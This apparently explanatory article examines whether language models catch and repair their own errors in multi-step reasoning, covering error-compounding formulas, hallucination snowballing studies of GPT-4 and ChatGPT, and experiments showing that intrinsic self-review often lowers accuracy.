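# Whether language models detect and recover from their own errors in multi-step reasoning

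## How errors build up in multi-step reasoning, and what recovery requires

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In autoregressive generation, the software that runs the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The model's context is all the text it reads when it produces the next token, including what it has already written. The basic procedure never deletes tokens, so the model can retract something only by writing more.

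Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through a written sequence of steps, each of which uses the earlier ones. For example, suppose a train sets out with 145 passengers, 35 get off and 20 get on at the first stop, and half of those aboard leave at the second. To find how many remain, a model might write 145 − 35 = 110, then 110 + 20 = 130, then 130 / 2 = 65. If it writes 120 in the first step instead, the next steps give 140 and 70. Both are calculated correctly from a wrong number, so the answer stays wrong unless the model later goes back and corrects the 120.

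### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, turned this worry into a one-line formula. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The slide shows all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it, and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun has since been more open about what the formula takes for granted. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption", and by September 2025, PPC Land reported, the slide itself carried the words "assuming independence of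 errors".

The same algebra applies to whole reasoning steps, which is the more useful form here. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write p for the probability of getting a step right. If p is the same at every step and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success after t steps is p^t. A model with p = 0.99 therefore completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%.

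One can also turn the question round and ask how long a task the model can manage at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that is about 69 steps. For s = 0.9, it is only about 10. Raising p to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which would hardly show, but it increases the length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues stress this implication of the formula, that small gains in step accuracy produce large gains in task length once accuracy is already high, though people usually cite the formula as a reason for pessimism.

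### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions about errors. The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent of one another, and the model cannot recover from them.

The error rate is probably not constant. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, while most carry little risk. If so, the exponent should be the number of hard decisions in an answer, not its length. An answer of 2,000 tokens with ten hard decisions, each 99% safe, would be correct about 90% of the time. The rate may also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy falls over a long task, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches one way this could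 happen, in which each earlier error left in the context slightly raises the chance of another.

The formula also leaves out failures in the plan itself. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that accumulating slips explain only how a model can fail to carry out a plan while writing. If the model misreads the train problem to mean that 35 people got on, its plan is wrong before any slip occurs, and neither a shorter answer nor more careful arithmetic would help.

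The most important assumption is that a model cannot recover from an error. One branch of LeCun's tree begins "145 − 35 = 120", continues "no, that should be 110", and reaches the correct answer, 65. If only the final answer counts, this branch is correct, and e is the chance of a slip that is never repaired, which could be much smaller than the chance of a slip. The formula still holds, but its result now depends on how often slips are repaired. With a slip rate of 1% per step, repairing nine slips in ten lowers the unrepaired rate to 0.1% and raises success over 100 steps from 36.6% to about 90%.

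### A model with recovery

Miranda proposes a simple rival to the compounding formula: a chain with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of moving in either direction at each step. Let ε be the chance that a run on track goes wrong at the next step, and ρ the chance that a run off track returns to a correct state. If x is the share of runs on track now, the share one step later is

x′ = x(1 − ε) + (1 − x)ρ

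The share stops changing when the runs going wrong balance the runs coming back, that is when xε = (1 − x)ρ. Solving for x gives a long-run share of

ρ / (ε + ρ)

With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, the share of steps on track is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. This is because a run stays on track for an average of 100 steps, then off track for an average of five, so it is on track for about 100 of every 105 steps. With ρ = 0, the share falls towards zero, as in the compounding formula. With ρ = 0.01, recovery is as rare as error, and the share settles at one half.

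So with recovery, the chance of being on track at a given step levels off instead of falling to zero, however long the run. But the chance of 100 steps with no slip at all is still 36.6%. *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) makes this point for a two-state chain of tokens, where how long errors last changes a constant factor in front of (1 − ε)^L, with L the length, but not the rate of decay. For a derivation in which only the last line counts, 95% is the relevant figure. If each step sends a payment or deletes a file, a later correction may come too late, and 36.6% is more relevant.

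The model's assumption that ρ is fixed is also optimistic. To return to a correct state, a language model has to correct the error and every later step that depended on it. In the train example, it has to replace the 120 and then redo two lines, and it would have more to redo if it had built more on the mistake. If ρ falls the longer an error stands, a run that misses its first chances to recover may never return to a correct state, and the real share of runs on track is lower than the formula gives.

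### Detection, location and repair

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides recovery into detection, location and repair, which researchers can set as separate tasks. In detection, the model judges whether a given solution to a problem is correct. In location, it finds the first wrong step in a solution that contains an error. In repair, it replaces that step with a correct one and reaches the right answer.

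If a model has to notice an error, locate it and correct it in that order, its chance of recovering is the product of its chances of success at each stage. A model that notices 80% of its errors, locates half of those, and writes a correct step for half of the errors it locates has a total recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, the value of ρ in the example above. The success rates at the other two stages limit how much improving any one stage can help. This calculation doesn't always apply, because a model can skip locating the error by starting the solution over, and it may then reach the right answer without knowing where the first attempt failed.

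A model can also raise a false alarm by judging correct work to be wrong. This does little harm if the model rechecks the work and keeps it, but a model that acts on a false alarm can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When a review helps

That risk makes it possible to state exactly when one round of review is worth having. Let A be the share of answers that are right before the review. Let g be the chance that the review turns a wrong answer into a right one, and f the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Afterwards the right answers are the old right ones that survived together with the wrong ones that the review mended:

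A′ = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)g

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive the same sum with 1 − f as the model's "confidence" and g as its "critique". Subtracting A from both sides leaves a change of (1 − A)g − Af. Accuracy therefore rises only if

(1 − A)g > Af

Suppose a model answers 95.5% of problems correctly and a review fixes 40% of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, 45 are wrong, and the review fixes 18 of them. If it also spoils more than 18 of the 955 correct answers, accuracy falls. So f, the share of correct answers the review spoils, must stay below 18/955, or about 1.9%. A reviewer that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers and spoils half of those has f = 5%, which lowers the model's accuracy.

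The strictness comes from the ratio A/(1 − A), the number of right answers for each wrong one. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) notes that this ratio rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%, so the same reviewing behaviour can improve a middling model but damage a good one.

| Accuracy before review | Right answers per wrong one | f must stay below, if g = 0.4 | f must stay below, if g = 1 |
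|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 95.5% | 21.2 | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The last column assumes a reviewer that corrects every wrong answer. Even this reviewer lowers the accuracy of a 99%-accurate model if it changes more than about one in a hundred right answers to wrong ones.

It also follows that accuracy before and after a review is of limited use by itself, because the two figures give only the difference between the number of answers corrected and the number spoiled. A review that changes nothing leaves accuracy the same, and so does one that corrects twenty answers and spoils twenty others. Reitich adds that g and f depend on the kind of review, the problems and the inputs, and are not fixed traits of a model.

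*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated review, assuming that g and f stay the same in every round and that the model sees only its latest answer. Under these assumptions, accuracy moves towards g/(f + g), whatever it was at the start. This is the two-state formula again, with rounds of review in place of steps of reasoning. The break-even condition (1 − A)g > Af is equivalent to A < g/(f + g), so a review helps exactly when the model's accuracy beforehand is below this limit.

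### Where the correction comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information about whether it is right. External feedback provides that information, for example through a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a known answer. The prompt may look much the same in both cases ("check your work and fix any mistakes"), but a reliable outside check can let the system leave right answers alone, which brings f down to zero. In Yang and colleagues' model, accuracy then climbs towards 100% as long as g is above zero, though there may be some kinds of mistakes that a language model cannot fix however many times it tries.

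A model without external feedback has to judge its own answer, and whatever led it to a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake. Such intrinsic self-correction can still work, because checking a result is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, a solution to an equation can be checked by substituting it back in. But the model must judge better when it checks the answer than when it produced it, at least in cases where the answer is wrong. External feedback also has limits. A program can pass its tests and still be faulty, and the known answers used as feedback in experiments are not available when someone needs the model to find the answer.

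The values of ε, ρ, g and f for actual models have to be measured, because these formulas don't determine them. The central question is when a model catches its own earlier mistake, when it builds on it or argues for it, and how much training and outside checks can change this.

### Passing errors on or correcting them

The same question arises when a system divides a large task among many calls to a model. A subcall is a separate call, with its own context, that handles part of a larger task and returns its result. The hope is that subcalls can correct errors along the way, making a long chain of them more reliable than one long run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) borrows this idea from communication and computing, where individual bits are constantly lost or flipped, but error correction lets the rest of the system work as if they were reliable.

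On a long telegraph line, a plain amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal, so the noise grows from one station to the next. A regenerating repeater decides whether each incoming pulse was a 0 or a 1 and sends out a clean pulse. Redundancy makes this decision possible in harder cases. Suppose each transmitted bit has a 1% chance of flipping. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the chance of a wrong bit drops to about 3 in 10,000, but only because the copies fail independently.

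A subcall can easily amplify an error in its input. If it receives the incorrect statement "140 passengers are aboard and half of them leave", it returns 70, which is the right calculation from wrong information. Its fresh context omits the earlier error, but also the line that would have exposed it. To correct the input, the subcall needs something to check it against, such as the original problem or a result that another call derived separately. The second result helps little if both calls tend to misread the problem in the same way, because they then agree on the same wrong number. The frequency of checks also matters, because a check after every step can stop an error before other steps build on it. When subcalls make further subcalls, an unchecked error can reach several branches.

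The subcall also has to leave correct inputs unchanged. The same break-even condition applies, with A as the share of inputs that are already correct. If 99% of inputs are correct, a subcall that fixes every incorrect one still does net harm if it breaks more than about 1% of the correct ones.

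## Wrong first answers about primes, senators and flights

For many questions, a language model states its answer first and explains it afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, they usually defended it in the explanation instead of exposing the mistake, often with false claims that the same model rejected in a separate conversation. They called this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

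### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The prime questions ask whether a number is prime, and every number is a randomly chosen prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always Yes. The senator questions ask whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college. The researchers removed by hand every state and college pair for which such a senator exists, so the right answer is always No. The flight questions list 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and ask whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The right answer is always No, because the two cities lie in unconnected parts of the network. Since the first city always has a flight out and the second always has a flight in, a model can't rule out a route by looking at either city alone.

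All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so supporting a wrong answer requires a particular type of false claim, such as factors of a prime number or a flight that isn't on the list. Researchers can extract that claim from the explanation and test it.

The questions are also hard to answer in one word. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Testing divisors or following flights takes a series of dependent steps, and larger problems need more of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer producing a single token can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel layers however large the input. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, route-finding and primality testing are outside this class. The result applies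 only above some level of difficulty, so it doesn't prove that a model can't tell at once whether a four-digit number is prime. It also doesn't cover the senator questions, which would need a search through many senators.

GPT-4 began with Yes or No 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time, answering before writing any of the steps that could have led to the answer.

### Asking about the false claim separately

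GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. In fact, 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked in a new session, without its first answer in the context, whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

On one flight question, GPT-4 gave a route of five flights, from F to H to K to G to B to I. Four of these were on the list it had been given, but the flight from K to G, which joined two otherwise unconnected parts of the network, was not. Given the same list in a new session, GPT-4 answered that there was no flight from K to G.

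GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated the false claim about Dartmouth when the researchers asked about it separately. They did not count such cases as snowballing, since the model may simply have had the fact wrong.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claim recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claim recognised |
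|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 (96.6%) | 442 of 500 | 417 (94.3%) |
| Primes | 339 of 500 | 125 (36.9%) | 374 of 500 | 346 (92.5%) |
| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 (64.1%) | 435 of 500 | 323 (74.3%) |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 answered 16.6% of questions correctly and recognised 87.03% of its false claims. ChatGPT answered 39.87% correctly and recognised 67.37%. (That last average uses a printed figure of 68.6% for the senators, although 98 of 153 is 64.1%.)

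These accuracy scores are out of date, and even in 2023 they were a poor measure of ability. Random guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4 scored far lower because it tended to give the same answer throughout each set, and that answer was always the wrong one. When the researchers repeated the test in March 2024, GPT-4 called 494 of the 500 primes composite.

The recognition scores have a related weakness, because the right answer to every question about a proposed factor is No. A model that tended to answer No would score well without checking anything. Zhang and colleagues do not report a matching test on true claims, which would have shown how often the models wrongly reject them. ChatGPT, at least, did not answer No every time, since it scored 36.9% on primes.

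### Reasoning before answering

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question prompts the model to do some of the reasoning before it answers. With this addition, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.40% to 3.87% and ChatGPT's from 60.13% to 9.40%. Both models answered every senator question correctly.

Most of the errors that remained with step-by-step reasoning still snowballed. GPT-4 could recognise the false claim in 55 of its 58 mistakes, and ChatGPT in 123 of its 141. In one of these, ChatGPT wrote that city E had flights to three cities when it had flights to only two, and in the next step it chose the flight that did not exist. Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4's snowballed claims from 1,086 to 55, mainly by preventing the first mistake. It did not make the model more likely to catch a mistake already in its reasoning.

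Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, did little to reduce errors. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.9, GPT-4's error rate fell only from 83.40% to 81.67%, and ChatGPT's from 60.13% to 58.53%. A higher temperature sometimes changes the first word, but whichever word the model produces stays in the context for the rest of the answer.

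Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) published an expanded version of the study under the same title, adding Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, which recognised 93.67% of its false claims. They also tried beam search on this model, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. In principle, a text that started with the right answer could become more probable than one that started with the wrong answer. But with ten candidates, the average error rate was 66.67%, the same as without beam search.

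The researchers also combined three numbers, three states or three pairs of cities into one question. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the errors snowballed. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models had gone back to stating answers before working them out.

### Knowledge and commitment

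The separate questions show that missing knowledge does not explain most of the false claims. GPT-4 answered correctly when asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, yet it had listed 13 as a factor to justify saying that 9677 is not prime. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text coherently. The coherent way to continue "No, 9677 is not prime" is with a factorisation, and because 9677 is prime, the model produces a false one. They add that finished texts seldom include their writers' corrections, so training includes few examples of a text that reverses itself.

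*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) suggests a slightly different mechanism, which would not require a general tendency towards consistency. A false premise may strengthen learned associations between words in the context and a false continuation. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not test it on snowballing.

It is harder to show that the wrong first word caused the false claim. The follow-up question removes the earlier answer from the context, but it also changes the task, since the model has to check a factor instead of producing one. A cleaner test would be to ask the model the same question about 13 with and without the wrong answer in the context.

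Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, come closer to a causal test by changing the answer inside the model. They recorded the internal activations of five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) just before the written reasoning began. They then subtracted the average activations before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers to get a direction in activation space. On most tasks, this direction separated future "yes" answers from future "no" answers more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most and the model presumably had not yet settled on an answer.

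The researchers then added or subtracted this direction while the model was writing, to push it towards the wrong answer. In one example, a model that had answered correctly now supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. So a model can fit its reasons to an answer even when it writes the reasons first, which may be why step-by-step prompting did not eliminate snowballing. Cox and colleagues also tried this on one reasoning model, and its answers rarely changed.

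### How one false claim raises the chance of the next

A biography or a long explanation contains many claims, and each could lead to further errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often this happens in three families of open models: Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3. A Claude model with web search split each response into single factual claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. Write S for a supported claim and U for an unsupported one. The relative risk is

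RR = P(next claim is U | this claim is U) / P(next claim is U | this claim is S)

If errors fell at random, RR would be 1. It could also exceed 1 simply because some topics are hard, so that a model gets nearly everything about them wrong. To reduce this effect, Chakrabarti kept only responses with at least one claim of each type. For Qwen3 the results were:

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
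|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| 4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| 8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

Relative risk rises with model size, although both error rates fall. From 1.7B parameters upwards, the difference between the two rates stays at about 0.2, and relative risk grows because fresh errors become rarer. The smallest model has a fresh-error rate of 0.74, so its relative risk could not exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35.

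The two-state formula from the previous section gives the long-run share of supported claims. For the 8B model, ε is 0.29 and ρ is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so the share is 0.50/0.79, or 63%. For the 0.6B model, it is 0.20/0.94, or 21%. "Recovery" here means only that the claim after a false one is true; the false claim remains uncorrected.

Some of the relative risk probably still comes from difficulty. Neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, and a model that lacks information about where someone studied is likely to get both the college and the year wrong. The steady rise in relative risk with model size also depends partly on the sampling. In a smaller test at temperature zero, the ratio stayed above 1 for every model but fell from 2.14 at 4B to 1.66 at 8B.

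### Why uncertainty detectors fire less on later errors

Many methods for detecting hallucinations rely on the model's own uncertainty. A simple measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is zero if one token has all the probability and large if many tokens share it. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to meanings. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the samples. If ten samples all name the same birthplace, the entropy is zero. If they name ten different places, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3.

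When a model hasn't learned where someone was born, its next-token entropy may be high just before it names a city. Once it has written "Lyon", the word "France" is easy to predict, so entropy is low even though the claim is false. Chakrabarti found that entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell halfway back to normal in less than one token.

To see whether the model was still going wrong at that point, Chakrabarti compared it with a larger model, called the oracle. For each possible next token x, let

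δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O the oracle's. If one draws x from the model's own distribution, the average of δ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The average of δ² splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL² + Var(δ)

Chakrabarti calls the variance "decoding risk". Its square root took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall halfway back, so the disagreement with the oracle lasted only a few words longer than the model's own uncertainty. A detector with access only to p_M cannot calculate this variance.

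Chakrabarti then tested semantic entropy on four Qwen3 models, sampling 25 responses to each prompt. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored 28–34% lower on average than the first in a run, although the later claims were nearly four times as common.

This may have another explanation. The program classed each sampled response as agreeing with the claim, contradicting it or neither, and computed entropy over these three groups. If a claim follows from an earlier invention, most of the other samples won't mention its subject, so they fall into the "neither" group and entropy is low, however uncertain the model is about the claim. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it doesn't show how well the detector separates them from false ones.

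### Reducing the disagreement

To find out whether the disagreement causes later errors, Chakrabarti reduced it while the model was writing. The oracle ran alongside, and whenever the model gave unusually little probability to the oracle's preferred token, the program changed the model's distribution for two tokens, from p_M to

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average of δ before the change. The squared term makes tokens less likely if their δ is far from this average in either direction. The program set λ to shrink the variance to a preset fraction, which was half in the best runs, and ν to keep the average at μ.

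In the rest of the response, the share of unsupported claims fell by between 35% (from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo-3-7B) and 74% (from 45.7% to 11.9% in Llama-3.2-3B). Chakrabarti acknowledges that this is an upper limit on what such a method could do. The method needs a larger model running at every step, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The Qwen3 and OLMo figures are based on only 20 to 23 responses per model. Chakrabarti held the average fixed so that the oracle would not simply supply the right word, but every change still depends on the oracle's probabilities. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

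In a further test, Chakrabarti made the change only between two consecutive unsupported claims, and this prevented the second claim in 21–60% of cases. But the test used only cases in which the second claim had originally been unsupported. Resampling the text from the same point without the change would also have made some of those claims true, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Whether bigger models are less reliable

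In the results table of *Reliability Scales Inversely*, bigger language models are mostly more reliable, although the paper's abstract begins by stating that they are less reliable. On one set of open-ended questions, the share of supported claims rises with each larger Qwen3 model, from 37.1% for the smallest to 75.2% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. OLMo-3 and Llama 3 models also improve with size on all three question sets. The only exceptions are that the 32B Qwen3 model does slightly worse than the 14B one on the other two sets.

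Chakrabarti's claim is based on "degradation", the relative rise in the error rate from the start of a response to the end. On the same open-ended questions, degradation is 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 152.8% for the largest. But the smallest starts with an error rate of 63.0% and the largest with 11.1%, so they end at roughly 72% and 28%. The larger model loses more accuracy over the response but is still far more accurate at the end. Its errors are fewer but more clustered, which matters to a reader who has already found one.

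### Evidence from reasoning models

Chakrabarti ran all the models with their thinking mode off, and the 2023 study predates reasoning models, which write a long train of thought before they answer. Writing the reasoning first removes the most obvious cause of the errors on primes and flights, the immediate Yes or No. But reasoning models may not be more truthful in general. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that they do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more on simple ones that need no reasoning. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which a specific change improved a model's reasoning and made it less factual, and found none.

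The closest repeat of the separate-question test on a reasoning model appears to be *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They gave 2,500 problems to two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the step got a fact wrong, rewrote that fact as a standalone question. The small models answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly. When a different large model judged the non-reasoning model's work, the share was about 59%.

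A reasoning model can still get things wrong that it gets right in isolation, but the cause need not be an earlier mistake. Hu and colleagues also added irrelevant but harmless conditions to a set of school mathematics problems, and the reasoning model's accuracy fell from 94.76% to 81.50%. Extra text can evidently cause errors even if all of it is true.

*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, on science and coding questions with a false statement in the prompt. On average, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower than with a true statement. The benchmark records whether a response accepts the false statement, works around it or explicitly corrects it. Explicit correction was uncommon, but larger models within a family did it more often. The rate was 7.6% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 26.5% for the largest. The largest Qwen3 model had the highest rate, 39.1%. GPT-5.2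 corrected only 3.7%, but its responses averaged 45 tokens, which left little room to discuss a false premise. The false statements also came from the researchers, and a model may treat its own earlier mistakes differently.

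## Asking a model to review its own answer

A model that justifies a mistake while writing an answer might still catch it if a second prompt tells it to check the answer. In early 2023, several research groups reported that this worked. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed at a task writes down what went wrong and reads those notes before its next attempt. Kim and colleagues used a similar cycle and reported gains of about 7% on school mathematics and 15% on common-sense questions.

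Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) retested such methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the gains disappeared when the model had to judge its answers by itself. They had started by asking why, if a model can correct its answer, it doesn't give the right one first.

### Answer, review, answer again

The test starts by giving the model the question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then given the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", followed by a prompt to improve the answer based on those problems. One round of review therefore takes three calls to the model, including the call for the original answer, and two rounds take five.

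Most of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of 1,221 common-sense questions with five options each. GPT-3.5 answered every question in both sets. To save money, the other models were tested on a random sample of 200 questions from each set.

Huang and colleagues first ran the procedure as Kim's group and the Reflexion group had, comparing each answer with the correct one and stopping once the two matched. They then removed this comparison, so the model's own review determined whether it kept its answer.

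| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping at the known answer | One review, no known answer | Two reviews, no known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | not tested | 88.0% | 90.0% |
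| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Reviewing an answer could lead GPT-3.5 to fix a mistake or to abandon a correct answer. In one GSM8K problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the quarter twice and got $18, then found the mistake on review and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, it correctly calculated that two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5, cost $75. After the same review prompt, it wrote that it had miscalculated and abandoned that answer.

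When the program uses the known answer to decide when to stop, it never asks for a review of a right answer, so the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, this also rewards guessing. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong. If it had picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried instead of reviewing, it would have corrected about a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. That would have corrected half of the errors and raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The actual reviews raised it to 89.7%, so 12.1 of the 13.9 percentage points gained could have come from being told when to stop.

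### Nine answers to gain and 191 to lose

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two. Only 9 answers were wrong at first, so even a review that fixed all of them would lower accuracy if it made more than 9 of the 191 correct answers wrong, or 4.7%. Two reviews left GPT-4 with 13 fewer correct answers, so they must have changed at least 13 of the original 191 from right to wrong, or 6.8%.

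The true share of right answers spoiled was probably higher. When the program ended the review as soon as GPT-4's answer matched the known one, GPT-4 corrected four of its nine errors. If it corrected as many without that help, the two reviews spoiled about 17 right answers, or 9% of them. Spoiling just 2.1% would cancel out four corrections.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. The result for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA fits this conclusion best, since one review changed about half or more of its correct answers to wrong ones. The evidence on GPT-4-Turbo is weaker. When a third version of the review prompt told it to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

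### Fairer comparisons

Reviewing also requires extra model calls, which could be used in other ways. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues reported that debate improved reasoning in a test on 100 problems. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all of GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. They compared debate with self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen.

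| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

A single response scored 76.7%, so debate did help, but voting helped more with the same number of responses. The second round of debate used three more responses without improving accuracy. A likely reason is that copies that have read each other's answers no longer make independent mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Self-review did even worse. With three calls to GPT-3.5, accuracy was 75.1% when two of the calls were used for review and 82.5% when three answers were put to a vote, though the vote used a slightly older version of the model.

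A review can also appear to work because the first prompt was poor. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given words. Madaan and colleagues reported that review raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. But they did not clearly state in the first prompt that the text had to include every word, while in the review prompt they told the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words before review and 75.1% after it.

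### Neutral prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that much of the damage came from the wording "Find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are problems to find. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When told to find problems, it writes that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked only to verify whether the response gives the most appropriate answer, it keeps its original answer.

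Liu and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions at temperature zero. Averaged over all the questions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 89.09% before review, 80.52% after being asked to review its answers in Huang and colleagues' wording, and 89.65% after being asked in neutral wording. The other three models also gained about one point each from the neutral review. The wording matters a great deal, but mostly because neutral wording prevents losses. On CommonSenseQA, the neutral review raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more right answer out of 1,221.

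Their argument about temperature concerns the verdict in the middle of the review. If a model gives probability α to the verdict "correct" at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it gives

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

With α = 0.8, the model picks the less probable verdict 20% of the time at T = 1, about 6% at T = 0.5, and never as T approaches zero. Temperature matters most when the verdict comes before the reasons, as it usually did with GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo usually gave its reasons first, and its results hardly changed with temperature. But temperature can't explain all the losses that Huang and colleagues found, because they ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero and accuracy still fell.

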